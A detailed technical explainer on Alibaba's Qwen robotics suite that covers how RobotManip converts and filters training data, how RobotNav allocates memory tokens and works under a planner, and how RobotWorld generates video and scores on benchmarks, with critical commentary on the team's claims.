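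With the base in place, the simulator MuJoCo works out the joint angles that bring the gripper to each position and draws the robot from the original camera's viewpoint. To put the robot into the scene, the software estimates the distance to everything in the picture and shows whichever surface is nearer. If the mug is 55 cm from the camera and one jaw is behind it at 60 cm, the mug hides the jaw. Without this step, the gripper would appear in front of everything it touched.

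The conversion doesn't simulate the mug. The mug moves in the converted video because a person moved it, even if the drawn gripper would have dropped it. *DexEngine* (2026), another project that converts human movement for robots, points out that movements copied without contact forces may fail to move the object. In the version by Wang and colleagues, the tolerance also lets a frame pass with the gripper almost 5 cm from its target, which is enough to miss a mug's handle.

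One way to check for this is to run the converted movements on a robot. *RoboPaint* (2026) reports an 84% success rate over ten tasks, but its recordings were much better, made in rooms with 14 video streams and with gloves that sensed touch, and the movements were converted for robot hands with fingers. The Qwen team reports no such test, so nobody knows what share of its 24,808 hours shows movements that would work.

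The team admits that approximations in the conversion and artefacts from the painting "bound the effective quality of synthesized data". Wang and colleagues add that the artefacts may get worse when objects hide much of the scene or the lighting is complex.

### Slowing people down

People move their hands faster than operators move robots by remote control. If RobotManip were trained on both at their original speeds, similar images would be paired with small steps in the robot data and large ones in the human data. The team therefore slows down the human data to match the robot data, by a factor of about 1.7 for EgoDex, 2.2 for EgoVerse and 4 for VITRA.

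For example, a hand that travels 30 cm in half a second covers 2 cm per frame at 30 frames per second. At 60% of that speed, the setting for EgoDex, the same movement takes 0.83 seconds and covers 1.2 cm per frame. The team calls its method frame subsampling, but dropping frames would by itself make the movement faster, so the slowdown presumably comes from treating the video as if it had a lower frame rate.

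Slowing the video doesn't make every movement suitable for a robot, because some movements depend on speed. For example, the motion that flips a pancake would leave it in the pan at a quarter of the speed.

### Filtering the recordings

Open datasets come from many laboratories, and some of their recordings are faulty. Before pretraining, the team ran the movement data through five filters:

1. **Sudden jumps.** The software fits a smooth curve to each signal and flags frames that are far from it and also show abrupt acceleration. In InternData-A1, where such jumps come from simulated collisions, it discards the whole demonstration.
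2. **Commands and motion.** It checks that the robot moved in the direction of its commands, at the same time or shortly afterwards.
3. **Extreme values.** It removes frames far outside the normal range for that type of robot. Grippers are exempt because they are usually either fully open or fully closed.
4. **Joints and gripper position.** It calculates where the gripper should be from the joint angles and compares this with the recorded position. The team mostly uses this to correct data rather than remove it.
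5. **Forward direction.** It rotates each dataset's coordinates so that the first axis always points forward from the robot.

The team found the worst problem by comparing commands with motion. The software first finds the delay that best lines up the two signals, then measures how often they change in the same direction. The team usually requires a score of at least 0.6 or 0.7. If a joint followed the direction of its command in 55 steps out of 100, it would score 0.55 and fail. This isn't a demanding standard, since two unrelated signals would agree about half the time.

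Even so, 81% of the demonstrations from UR-type arms in RoboMIND failed, and the team excluded them. *RoboMIND* (2024) is a varied collection of 107,000 demonstrations, and these failures are only in the UR subset. Possible causes include unsynchronised clocks and lost data packets. The videos may be fine, but a model trained on these recordings would associate the images with the wrong commands.

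The comparison of joints with gripper positions showed that two datasets can use different conventions for the joint angles of the same robot model. The template described in the previous section puts each joint in the right slot, but the angles must also follow the same convention across datasets.

Three further checks compare different kinds of data:

- **Instruction and video.** A VLM judges whether the robot does what the instruction describes. If the answer is no or unclear, several VLMs vote.
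- **Video and joint readings.** The software draws the robot from its recorded joint angles and measures how well the drawing overlaps with the robot in the video.
- **Video quality.** It removes black, corrupted or blurred frames and long stretches without movement, but keeps important moments such as a gripper closing.

These checks are less useful for the synthesized video. The software draws the robot from its joint angles, so the two will usually match. A VLM may also accept a video in which a mug rises off the table as instructed, even if the gripper isn't holding it. In the follow-up, the prompt even includes an instruction to tolerate small errors in position and different ways of grasping.

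The team doesn't say how much data it removed in total. Wang and colleagues got 18,561 synthesized hours from almost the same videos and the same 15 robots, a quarter less than the RobotManip corpus. *PDRVLA* (2026), a later robot model, applied the conversion to EgoDex's 829 hours with 12 robots and kept about 2,646 hours, or 220 per robot. The PDRVLA developers also standardised the data, which may explain part of the drop, but the number of synthesized hours depends a lot on how developers process the videos.

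The filters apply only to pretraining. The team uses all the demonstrations when it fine-tunes RobotManip for a particular robot or benchmark.

### Images, text and the claim of open data

Alongside movement data, RobotManip trains on about 28 million image-and-text samples, including picture captions, charts, science problems and text in several languages. The team's experiments suggest that this mixture helps most on tests that differ from the training data.

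Some of the samples reuse the robot demonstrations and human videos. For the exercise in which RobotManip describes a scene and names the next action, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus writes the example answers. It gets a summary of what the robot has done so far and six frames from the next few seconds, which might show the robot reaching for the mug. Its answer may only use evidence from the current images, because RobotManip won't have the future frames. In other samples, RobotManip has to describe a short clip of someone's hands or predict the path that a hand or gripper will take across the picture.

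Alibaba says it built the 38,100-hour corpus from open robot datasets and human videos "without any proprietary data collection". This is true of the movement data in the sense that Alibaba used only other people's datasets. Apple offers EgoDex as a public download. EgoVerse is less open, since companies recorded the part that Alibaba used and the project controls access to its data.

The claim doesn't cover everything that went into the model. The team lists "proprietary data" among the sources of its 28 million image-and-text samples but doesn't say how much. It also fine-tuned RobotManip on 22.9 hours of remote-controlled demonstrations for its main physical trials on an ALOHA robot. An outsider could therefore gather most of the same movement data but couldn't recreate the image-and-text mixture.

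## How Qwen-RobotNav steers a moving robot

Driving to a mug takes fewer numbers than picking it up. RobotNav receives an instruction and pictures from the robot's cameras, including some from earlier in the journey, and predicts eight waypoints:

W = (x₁, y₁, θ₁), (x₂, y₂, θ₂), …, (x₈, y₈, θ₈)

Each waypoint gives a distance ahead of the robot (x), a distance to the side (y) and a heading (θ), so eight waypoints make 24 numbers. Much of the indoor training data comes from the Habitat simulator, where a standard step is 25 cm forward or a 15° turn. Eight of those steps move the robot 2 m at most, so the model has to predict new waypoints many times on the way to the kitchen.

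RobotNav closely follows NavFoM, a model that Zhang, Li and colleagues described in *Embodied Navigation Foundation Model* (2025). Jiazhao Zhang is the first author on both projects. Like RobotNav, NavFoM predicts eight waypoints from camera images and an instruction. In NavFoM's physical tests, each robot's own control software then steered it along the predicted path. The main change in RobotNav is that another program can adjust how much past camera footage the model receives, and in how much detail.

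### A large VLM with a small output head

RobotNav's three sizes are built on the 2B, 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3-VL, an older VLM than the one in RobotManip. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the image encoder has about 300 million parameters in the two smaller versions and 400 million in the 8B version. A small network then merges each 2×2 block of image patches into one token for the language model.

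The Qwen team adds an output head, a four-layer network 512 units wide that turns the language model's final output into the 24 numbers. At those dimensions, the head of the smallest RobotNav has about 1.6 million parameters, less than a thousandth of the whole model. RobotManip's action expert is roughly 60 times as large as this head. The team kept the head small so that most of the spatial reasoning stays in the language model, which already has general knowledge about rooms and objects.

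The head needs only one calculation, whereas RobotManip's expert repeats its flow-matching steps. But the head brings back the averaging problem from the vase example, because the team trains it to minimise the squared error between the predicted and recorded waypoints. AMAP CV Lab, part of Alibaba's map unit, cites this problem as a reason for using flow matching in its navigation model, *ABot-N0* (2026).

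The problem may be uncommon in practice. The instruction often determines which way to go, and a robot slightly to one side of an obstacle usually has one obvious route. RobotNav also scores higher than ABot-N0 on simulated route-following, so averaging can't be ruining many of its routes. But the Qwen team didn't try a flow-matching head on RobotNav, so how much the simpler design hurts performance is unknown.

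The team rescales the waypoints much as it does RobotManip's movements, but gives each dataset its own scale factor because distances in a flat and on a road differ so much. If the factor were 2 m for an indoor robot and 40 m for a car, an output of 0.5 would mean 1 m for the robot and 20 m for the car.

### Camera names and robot types in plain words

The encoder's tokens don't show which camera took a picture or when, so RobotNav's input labels every picture in ordinary English. A heading such as "Time step 0" introduces each moment, and a name such as "Front View" or "Front Left View" comes before each picture. The team also tried angles, such as "right 90 degrees", but names worked slightly better. Qwen3-VL already took similar labels as input, since its developers put the time before video frames as text, for example "3.0 seconds".

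NavFoM used learned tokens that encode the time and the exact angle of the camera. These tokens differ for cameras at 30° and 60°, while both might be labeled "Front Right" in plain words. But with plain-word labels, a customer can describe a new arrangement of cameras without adding any parts to the model.

The prompt also specifies the type of robot. For an indoor robot, it begins "Imagine you are a robot programmed for navigation tasks", and for a car, it mentions autonomous driving. The team says that supporting a drone would require only a new prompt. This seems too optimistic, because RobotNav's waypoints have no height, so it could only steer a drone at a fixed altitude. None of the five kinds of task in its training data involves drones. NavFoM's training data does include drone flights, and its waypoints have a fourth number for height.

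### How much of the past a task needs

A robot might be told to "go past the sofa, take the second door on the left and stop by the fridge". When it reaches a door on the left, its current pictures don't show whether it has already passed another one, so it needs pictures from earlier in the route to work out how much of the instruction it has completed.

To follow a man in a blue T-shirt, the robot instead needs to know where he is now and which way he is moving. A picture from a minute ago may show him in another room. When the robot is searching for a mug, older pictures help it avoid rooms it has already searched, but once the mug is in view, the latest pictures matter most.

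Keeping every picture in full detail would be slow. A typical route in RxR, a route-following benchmark, takes about 122 steps, according to Zhang and colleagues. With four cameras, that makes 488 pictures, or about 125,000 tokens at 256 tokens each. Qwen3-VL accepts up to 256,000 tokens, so the pictures would fit, but the model would have to process them all before each new movement. RobotNav's budget is normally 2,048 to 4,096 tokens, about 2% to 3% of the 125,000.

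Keeping more frames doesn't necessarily help, even on long routes. *SimpleVLN* (2026) reports that another route-following model had a success rate of 53.6% with eight past frames spread evenly over the route, against 51.9% with every frame. The model needs frames from far back along the route, but it doesn't need many of them. In the Qwen team's test of route-following, RobotNav succeeded most often when it strongly favoured recent frames, so a detailed view of the present matters there too.

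Under its token budget, RobotNav still drops some pictures entirely. *NavTTT* (2026), a later method, stores information from selected pictures in a small set of weights that it updates during the journey. The model can then use information about a landmark after its picture has left the input. RobotNav's model has no equivalent, although the planner described below keeps notes.

NavFoM, an earlier model by Zhang and colleagues, samples past frames using a "forgetting curve", which makes it more likely to keep recent ones, and ties the curve to an adjustable token budget. The *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* understates this by describing NavFoM's sampling as uniform and presenting adjustable memory as something earlier models lacked. RobotNav adds separate control over recency, cameras and the choice of frames, along with training that prepares the model for changes in all of them.

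### Dividing the tokens among the pictures

RobotNav first chooses which moments to keep. In "random" mode it samples them from the whole journey, and in "latest" mode it takes the most recent ones. It then gives each picture a weight:

weight = exp(γ·t / (T′ − 1)) × camera weight

Here T′ is the number of moments it has kept, and t numbers them from 0 for the oldest to T′ − 1 for the newest. The setting γ controls how much more weight recent pictures get. At γ = 0 every moment has equal weight, at γ = 1 the newest has 2.7 times the weight of the oldest, and at γ = 3 it has 20 times as much. The camera weight is usually highest for the front camera, which shows obstacles and the way ahead, and lowest for the back one.

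RobotNav gives every picture a minimum number of tokens, then divides the rest of the budget among the pictures in proportion to their weights. If a picture gets more than the maximum, RobotNav divides the surplus among the others by the same rule, and repeats this until no picture is over the maximum.

For example, take four moments and four cameras, with weights of 2 for the front, 1 for the right, 0.5 for the back and 1 for the left. Let γ be 2, the budget 2,048 tokens, the floor 4 and the ceiling 256. The time weights are then 1, 1.95, 3.79 and 7.39, and all 16 picture weights add up to 63.6. The floors use 64 tokens, which leaves 1,984 to share out. The newest front picture has a weight of 7.39 × 2 = 14.78, so it would get

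4 + 1,984 × 14.78 / 63.6 ≈ 465 tokens

That is well over the ceiling, so RobotNav cuts it to 256 and has 209 tokens to give to the other pictures. Those extra tokens push three more pictures over 256: the newest left and right ones, and the front one from the moment before. Their surplus goes to the remaining 12 pictures, which share 1,024 tokens. The final allocation is:

| Moment | Front | Right | Back | Left | Total |
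|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 78 | 41 | 22 | 41 | 182 |
| Second | 148 | 76 | 40 | 76 | 340 |
| Third | 256 | 144 | 74 | 144 | 618 |
| Newest | 256 | 256 | 140 | 256 | 908 |

RobotNav resizes each picture to fit its number of tokens, so pictures with fewer tokens have lower resolution. The 2B version of Qwen3-VL uses patches 16 pixels wide, according to a model comparison in *ReLoop-UME* (2026), so a token made from four patches covers 32 × 32 pixels. A picture with 256 tokens therefore has about as many pixels as a 512 × 512 image, and one with 22 tokens about as many as a 150 × 150 image. A mug 60 pixels wide in the newest front picture would be about 18 pixels wide in the oldest back one.

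The ceiling reduces the effect of the weights. In this example, the newest moment has 7.4 times the weight of the oldest but gets only five times as many tokens, and its front and side pictures end up equally detailed. With a budget of 4,096 tokens, all 16 pictures would reach the ceiling, so γ and the camera weights would have no effect. These settings matter more when the robot keeps a longer history, because more pictures then share the token budget.

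The team calls the rule a heuristic and thinks a more principled one could improve on it. For instance, the rule doesn't depend on what a picture shows, so a blank wall in front of the robot gets more tokens than a mug on its left.

### Why the settings vary during training

A model that always trained with the same settings could come to depend on them. If the newest front picture always had 256 tokens, for example, a smaller one might confuse it. The team therefore draws new settings at random for every training sample:

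| Setting | Range in training |
|---|---|
| Token budget | 2,048 to 4,096 |
| γ | 1 to 3 |
| Front camera weight | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| Floor per picture | 1 to 8 tokens |
| Ceiling per picture | 128 to 256 tokens |
| Choice of moments | random or latest, equally often |

As a result, a planner can switch from a long, sparse memory to a short, detailed one mid-task without retraining. According to the report's abstract, RobotNav is robust to "any" configuration, but the main text limits this to the range used in training, with moderate extrapolation beyond it. That range excludes γ = 0, which gives old and new moments equal weight, though this setting might be useful for searching a large building.

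The team also varies the simulated robot's camera, placing it 0.5 to 1.5 m above the floor with a field of view of 90° to 120°. These ranges cover both a low robot dog and a taller wheeled robot.

### The 15.6 million training samples

A training sample for navigation consists of some pictures, an instruction and the path that follows. The team's counts for each kind of data add up as follows:

| Type of data | Samples | Share |
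|---|---|---|
| Following written routes | 5.63 million | 36% |
| Driving | 3.22 million | 21% |
| Searching for objects | 2.00 million | 13% |
| Following people | 1.49 million | 10% |
| Going to a given point | 0.98 million | 6% |
| Generated video | 0.04 million | under 1% |
| Images and text | 2.26 million | 14% |
| Total | 15.6 million | 100% |

The number of separate journeys is much smaller. The route-following samples come from about 30,000 routes in two benchmarks, R2R and RxR, or nearly 190 samples per route. The team takes a sample at every step, with one camera and with four, and adds reworded instructions. It also uses an image-editing model, Qwen-Image-Edit, to make the simulated rooms look like photographs. The robot always starts these samples from a point on the correct route, so they offer little practice in recovering from a wrong turn. The driving samples also include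 variants of the same recorded drive, with or without an instruction, the car's current state or its earlier path.

When the task is to reach a given point, the prompt contains the target's coordinates and the robot's position, so the robot needs a way to track where it is. Some targets are almost straight ahead, while others are 6 to 10 m away through other rooms. Another 62,000 samples train the model to follow simple commands such as "Turn left 90 degrees".

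#### Search paths that backtrack

The shortest path to a mug is a poor lesson in searching, because it goes straight to a place the robot has no way of knowing. The team instead generates paths that explore:

1. Software takes a floor plan from the simulator and thins the open space to a network of lines running down the middle of rooms and corridors.
2. It picks a start and an end at random. The robot follows the lines, chooses a branch at random at each junction and turns back at dead ends until it reaches the branch with the end point.
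3. The software smooths this path into a curve.
4. At the end, the robot faces a random direction, and a VLM names an object it can see there, such as a mug. If the VLM finds nothing suitable, the team discards the path.

The VLM can name anything in view, so the targets aren't limited to a fixed list, and the paths show the robot leaving a dead end and trying elsewhere. The team says these data also teach the model to use knowledge of where objects are likely to be, but random turns can't teach much of that. A path that ends at a mug may have gone through two bedrooms first because the software chose those branches. If the VLM names a common object such as a chair, the robot may already have passed several on the way, and the team describes no check for this. RobotNav tends to take longer routes than some rivals when it searches, which the team attributes to this training.

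#### Samples from generated video

The team makes 40,000 samples from generated video, without a simulator or real camera. A language model writes an instruction and a description of a walk through a place such as a hospital or a park, and a video generator turns the description into a clip of about five seconds, seen from the walker's point of view. A vision-language model rejects clips that don't match the instruction or in which the walker hits something. Another model estimates the camera's path from the images, and a final filter removes impossible movements, such as a sudden jump of several metres.

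These clips add places that have no 3D model. But the path in a generated video is estimated rather than measured, so any error in the estimate becomes part of the training target. The clips make up only about 0.25% of the samples, so they probably don't help or harm the model much.

#### Images, text and the cost of training

The image-and-text data includes about a million general samples, such as questions about pictures and charts. Another 873,000 concern navigation. In some of these, RobotNav must summarise the journey so far, describe each camera's view, judge how much of the instruction the robot has completed and explain the next move. The remaining 362,000 or so present whole routes as conversations in which the model picks the next position from a set of marked options. The team includes this data because models trained only on paths tended to default to reflex-like sequences of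 movements.

The combined loss is

L = L_traj + λ·L_VL

where L_traj is the squared error in the waypoints, L_VL is the error in predicting the next word, and λ is 1. Each sample contributes to only one of the two. For comparison, the language error has a weight of 0.1 in RobotManip, and in NavFoM Zhang and colleagues multiplied the waypoint error by ten because it tends to be a small number.

Training the 8B version took 2,816 Nvidia H100 GPU-hours, equivalent to 44 hours on 64 chips. NavFoM, a slightly smaller model trained on 12.7 million samples, took 4,032. These figures exclude the much larger amount of computing used to train Qwen3-VL beforehand and the resources used to produce the data.

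### A planner that calls RobotNav as a tool

Each time the planner, Qwen3.6-Plus, calls RobotNav, it supplies a sub-goal in words, a task mode and a set of memory settings. There are four task modes:

- **VLN** follows a written route.
- **PointNav** goes to a given position.
- **ObjNav** searches for an object.
- **Tracking** follows a moving target or one the robot has just seen.

All four use the same model weights. The planner mainly changes the token budget, γ and the choice between random and latest moments, while the camera weights and the limits per picture usually stay at the robot's defaults. The planner can also call other tools to detect objects or describe a scene, but only RobotNav predicts waypoints.

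This division of labour suits the speeds of the two models, because RobotNav makes about five predictions a second while the planner only has to act when a stretch of the journey ends or the plan changes. The planner describes each sub-goal in ordinary language, so a developer can use a different planner without retraining RobotNav. The team ran the same system with an older planner, Qwen3.5-Plus.

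After each call, connecting software turns the journey into a short evidence record. The record lists the sub-goal, the mode and settings, the progress, the notable objects, the outcome and the frame numbers of a few key pictures, which the planner can use to retrieve those pictures later. Sending back every picture would soon fill the planner's input, and reporting only "not found" would leave out where the robot had looked.

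The software also keeps an evidence notebook for the whole errand. It holds lasting conclusions, such as which rooms the robot has searched, where the object might be and which guesses turned out wrong. Later entries can correct earlier ones, but the old versions remain available for checking.

### Looking for a mug in two calls

In the team's example of the record, the planner calls RobotNav in ObjNav mode with the sub-goal "Search the kitchen area for a mug". This kind of search needs a large budget and a weak preference for recent pictures, for example 4,096 tokens, γ = 1 and random moments.

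RobotNav steers the robot into the kitchen, past the countertop and the dining table. The returned record lists a sink, a countertop and a round table, with no mug visible, and gives the outcome as "target not found". It references key frames 18 and 31. The notebook entry also lists a shelf in the corridor as still a possible location for the mug, based on key frame 12, which was presumably taken before the robot reached the kitchen.

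The team's example ends there, but the planner might next retrieve frame 12, run the object detector on it and find a possible mug. It would then call RobotNav with the sub-goal "Go to the shelf in the corridor and find the mug". ObjNav would again be a sensible mode, because PointNav needs the shelf's position, which a picture alone doesn't provide. Because the target is nearby this time, the planner could choose 2,048 tokens, γ = 3 and the latest moments, which would give RobotNav a sharper view of the shelf as the robot approaches. If the mug is there, the new record would include a key frame showing it, which the planner could check before reporting success.

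The notebook saves the robot from searching the kitchen twice, but it can also make a mistake last longer. If the mug was behind the kettle, the note "no mug observed" is true, but it makes the kitchen look fully searched. Retrieving frames 18 and 31 wouldn't help if the kettle hides the mug in both, so the planner would have to send the robot back to look from another angle.

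## How Qwen-RobotWorld generates video of possible futures

RobotWorld turns a picture and a sentence into a short video. It is the largest model in the suite, with about 27 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-VL, with 7 billion parameters, encodes the sentence, and a diffusion transformer with 20 billion generates the video. A third network, a variational autoencoder (VAE) with 127 million parameters, compresses video frames into a grid of numbers for the transformer and turns the transformer's output back into frames.

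### From a picture and a sentence to a clip

The VAE's design comes from Wan, Alibaba's general-purpose video generator. In the original Wan, the VAE reduces each block of 8 × 8 pixels over four frames to one position in the grid. RobotWorld's transformer then groups these positions into 2 × 2 blocks, so each token covers 16 × 16 pixels over four frames if the compression is the same as in the original Wan. The *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* gives a limit of 48,360 video tokens, exactly enough for 121 frames at 832 × 480 pixels, or five seconds at 24 frames per second.

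The transformer generates the clip by flow matching, which RobotManip also uses to generate movements. The first frame's tokens hold the real picture, and all the others start as noise. RobotWorld marks the first frame as noise-free and leaves it unchanged while refining the rest.

An instruction such as "pick up the mug by the handle" goes through Qwen2.5-VL, whose weights stay fixed while RobotWorld trains. A small trainable layer converts its output for the transformer, which has 60 blocks, each with one set of weights for text tokens and another for video tokens. Within a block, all the tokens exchange information in a single attention step, so video tokens for the handle can use the word "handle", and the token for "mug" can receive information about where this particular mug is. In RobotManip, by contrast, information flows only from the Qwen model to the action expert.

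To generate video from several cameras, the team joins two to four views side by side into one wide picture, which RobotWorld generates as a whole. Attention across the views can keep an object in matching places, but RobotWorld has no 3D model of the scene to guarantee this.

The team argues that a full VLM is better than a lighter text encoder because it can parse complicated instructions and has general knowledge, such as that robot arms are rigid. That may be right, but the team reports no comparison with a lighter encoder. As the team describes it, Qwen2.5-VL encodes only the text, so any knowledge about rigid arms has to reach the video through the text encoding.

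### What a sentence leaves out

A Franka arm, a humanoid and a car need different numerical commands, but Qwen-RobotWorld takes the action as a sentence for all of them. Every recording becomes the same kind of training example, a video paired with a sentence, so the team can train one model on more than 20 embodiments and 500 categories of action. The starting picture shows which robot is involved, so a new robot doesn't need a new input format.

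Instructions in ordinary language are less precise than joint commands, which specify a movement exactly. "Slide the mug to the right" could mean a movement of 5 cm or 15 cm, and "grip it firmly" doesn't specify a force. Longer sentences can narrow the range.

Suppose RobotManip produces two chunks of movement, one that closes the gripper on a mug's handle and one that closes it 2 cm to the side. Both are attempts to "pick up the mug by the handle", so RobotWorld would get the same input for both and couldn't show that the second one misses. RobotWorld's longer training captions also describe the consequences of the action, such as the mug rising off the table, so the model can learn to show a stated outcome without having to predict it.

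Later work contradicts the Qwen team's claim that robot-specific commands such as joint angles "cannot generalize across embodiment types". In *Render the Robot, Generate the World*, Jangir, Mirakhor and colleagues (2026) draw the robot along its planned path, as the camera would show it, and give a video model these drawings and the joint numbers. They leave the text input empty. One version of their model covers eight embodiments, including human hands and a humanoid. On three robot arms, using the drawings with the numbers improved results on new movements by 1 decibel over the numbers alone, or roughly a fifth less squared error per pixel.

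This approach requires a 3D model of each robot and a calibrated camera, neither of which RobotWorld needs for ordinary use. It also doesn't guarantee correct contact physics, a limitation that *Robot-Factored World Models via Robot Rendering* (2026) warns of in its own use of similar drawings.

RobotWorld has one mode that accepts exact motion as input, Scene2Robot, which converts a video of a person into a video of a robot. It takes the human video, with the hands masked out, and a simulated video of the robot making the movement, and combines them into a realistic clip. The team shows examples with eight robots but gives no scores for them.

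### The 8.6 million training clips

The team calls its training corpus Embodied World Knowledge. It pairs about 8.6 million clips and images with captions:

| Type of data | Approximate size | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation, one camera view | 4.3 million | 50% |
| Manipulation, two to four views together | 1.6 million | 19% |
| Driving and indoor navigation | 0.2 million | 2% |
| General video and images | 2.6 million | 30% |

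The manipulation data includes video of people working in kitchens and of single-armed, two-armed and humanoid robots. Much of it comes from open collections such as RoboMIND and Agibot-World, and some comes from Qwen-Aloha, an internal Alibaba dataset. Because RobotWorld learns only from video and text, it can also use recordings with faulty movement data, such as those the team excluded from RobotManip's training.

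The driving sources contain 1.74 million clips (2,405 hours), so the team kept only a small part of them. The indoor navigation data has only 6,064 simulated walks, totaling 5.8 hours.

A VLM writes the captions in five steps. It names the goal of the clip, breaks the action into movements with an estimated speed and force, and describes the visible effects. It then writes a long caption of 50 to 100 words and a short one of 15 to 30. For the mug, the long caption would include the camera view, the type of robot, the approach, the grip and the lift, while the short one might be "Seen from the head camera, a two-armed robot picks up a white mug by its handle and lifts it". Training uses each version half the time, so the model can handle both detailed and brief instructions.

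Another language model checks the captions for accuracy and detail, and people review some of them. If one kind of clip keeps getting poor captions, the team rewrites the prompt for that kind. The captions can describe only what is visible, so they leave out things like how heavy a mug is.

The team makes some of the data, pairs for Scene2Robot, by converting human video much as it does for RobotManip, with 14 robot arms. For another 80,000 or so episodes, it renders each robot movement twice, once in plain MuJoCo graphics and once with realistic light and shadow. RobotWorld can learn from these pairs how to make plain graphics look like a photograph.

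### From general video to robots

Training starts with still images and then adds video, which RobotWorld learns to generate from text alone or from text and a first frame. The team keeps still images in the training data because the model learns from them what objects look like, which helps keep a mug from changing shape halfway through a clip. This stage uses general video from 14 platforms and first-person recordings of people using their hands.

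The second stage is 70% robot and other embodied data and 30% general data. It has four phases:

1. manipulation from a single view
2. wrist cameras and other viewpoints
3. several views generated together
4. difficult tasks, such as pouring and folding, and data from other domains

Within the embodied part, about 90% of the samples are ordinary manipulation, 5% are joined camera views, and 5% are driving and navigation, so driving and navigation make up only about 3.5% of this stage. Alibaba Cloud's announcement, *Qwen-RobotWorld*, claims that the physical knowledge from each domain reinforces the others. The team hasn't tested this against a model trained on manipulation alone, and it shows example clips for driving and navigation but no separate scores.

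### Three uses that the team proposes but doesn't measure

The team suggests using RobotWorld to make training data, test control policies (models such as RobotManip that choose a robot's movements), and plan, but doesn't measure whether it helps with any of these.

For training data, RobotWorld could generate clips of a robot picking up hundreds of different mugs. A policy also needs the movements, so a second model has to estimate them from the changes between frames. Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DreamGen*, did this with an earlier version of Wan, after fine-tuning it on recordings of the robots they used. They combined the generated clips with a small number of real demonstrations, usually 10 to 13 per task:

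| Robot | Tasks | Success with real data only | With generated clips added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR1 humanoid | 4 | 37% | 46.4% |
| Franka arm | 3 | 23% | 37% |
| SO-100 arm | 2 | 21% | 45.5% |

They also trained the humanoid on generated clips of 14 new behaviours, such as watering flowers. Its average score rose from 11.2% to 43.2%, counting partial credit on some tasks.

How well a robot policy learns from generated video depends heavily on the video model. In *WorldArena*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the policy π0.5 on 25 generated examples per task from each of six models. On a simulated task with a bottle, success ranged from 1% to 45%, compared with 77% using real training data. On a task with a bell, it ranged from 21% to 71%, compared with 66% using real data. The RobotWorld report shows generated clips that might be useful for training, but the team didn't train a policy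 on them.

To test a policy without a robot, a world model has to generate the result of each movement the policy proposes, and the policy then uses the new pictures to choose its next movement. RobotWorld takes sentences as input, so it would need a new way to receive movements before it could be used for this, and the report has no example of such a test.

*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of feeding movements into a small Wan model. Using attention barely improved how well the generated arm followed the correct path, raising the score from 0.158 to 0.162 on a scale up to 1. Supplying the movements as images lined up with the video raised it to 0.353. The paper also found that general video models drift over 40 seconds, with changes in the viewpoint and the objects. A loop built on RobotWorld would face the same problem if it had to join several short clips, because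 each clip would start from the mistakes in the last one.

Even models that take movements as input can overstate how often a policy succeeds. Shang and colleagues tested five versions of π0.5 inside two such models. CtrlWorld, one of the two models, ranked the versions much as a conventional simulator did, but both models showed more successes than the simulator. A developer might still use CtrlWorld to choose between policies, but not to estimate how often a policy will succeed.

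A robot could plan by generating a video of the mug being picked up and converting it into movements. The RobotWorld report shows that changing one word in an instruction, such as the object or the destination, leads to a different video from the same starting picture. A planner would need that ability, but the team doesn't have a robot carry out any of the generated plans. When Shang and colleagues tested plans from six other models in simulation, success ranged from 1% to 20% on the bottle task and from 19% to 35% on the bell task. π0.5 succeeded in 77% and 66% of attempts, respectively.

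### Results on four video benchmarks

The team compares RobotWorld with other robot world models and, on three of the four benchmarks, with general video generators such as Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2:

| Benchmark | What it scores | RobotWorld | Best other model | RobotWorld's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWMBench | Stable scene, gripper path, match with the task | 4.60 | LVP, 4.05 | 1st of 11 |
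| DreamGen Bench | Instructions and physics with a humanoid | 4.952 out of 6 | LVP, 4.758 | 1st of 6 |
| WorldModelBench | Instructions, common sense and physics | 8.99 out of 10 | Wan 2.6, 9.27 | 3rd of 11 |
| PBench | Physical behaviour and picture quality | 0.804 out of 1 | Veo 3, 0.827 | 4th of 11 |

#### EWMBench

*EWMBench* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares generated clips with real recordings of the same task. Software measures how stable the scene is and how closely the gripper follows the recorded path, and a VLM describes the clip and looks for logical errors. The overall score is the sum of eight measures. The standard procedure generates three clips per recording and keeps the one with the best path, so the score doesn't represent a typical attempt.

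RobotWorld's lead comes mainly from its scores for the gripper's path. It scores 0.566 on a measure based on the largest gap between the two paths, ahead of LVP, a model that generates video plans for robots, at 0.425. RobotWorld also has the most stable scenes. Sora 2 is slightly better at matching the speed of the movement, and RobotWorld comes eighth on one measure of how well the steps match the task. Its clips are the second least varied among those from the 11 models, which could be a drawback for making training data.

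The ranking covers only the models Alibaba chose to include. Hu and colleagues reported 4.70 for a version of EnerVerse they fine-tuned for this kind of robot, but Alibaba's table omits it. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because EnerVerse's comes from ten tasks and RobotWorld's from 21 recordings of seven tasks. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026) points out this difference between the published table and the public test set. Alibaba's table appears to mix results from both sets of tasks, since all its figures for Nvidia's Cosmos match the original ten-task results.

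RobotWorld's training data may also have given it an advantage. The benchmark's recordings come from Agibot-World, which is part of RobotWorld's training corpus, and the team doesn't say whether it removed the test recordings from that corpus.

#### DreamGen Bench

DreamGen Bench tests models on new environments, objects and behaviours, using a GR1 humanoid. RobotWorld leads on three of the six scores, including both for new objects. It comes third at following instructions in new environments, with 0.793 against GigaWorld's 0.933, and third for new behaviours.

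Qwen2.5-VL encodes instructions inside RobotWorld and also evaluates whether the generated clips follow them. If it misinterprets an instruction, RobotWorld might generate the wrong action and still get a good score. The team doesn't check the scores against human ratings.

#### WorldModelBench and PBench

*WorldModelBench* (2025) scores videos with a judge model fine-tuned on human ratings. RobotWorld's total of 8.99 is just ahead of Cosmos, at 8.94, and behind Veo 3 and Alibaba's own Wan 2.6. RobotWorld ranks second in physics but seventh in common sense, which covers the quality of individual frames and the movement between them.

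The team highlights RobotWorld's perfect scores for Newton's laws, conservation of mass, fluids and gravity, but most of these hardly distinguish it from the other models. Ten of the 11 models get full marks for Newton's laws, ten do for gravity, and none scores below 0.99 for fluids. The conservation of mass score stands out more because only one other model, the general video generator Kling, matches it. The fifth category tests whether objects pass through each other, which matters most for a gripper closing on a mug. RobotWorld scores 0.94 there, and three models do better.

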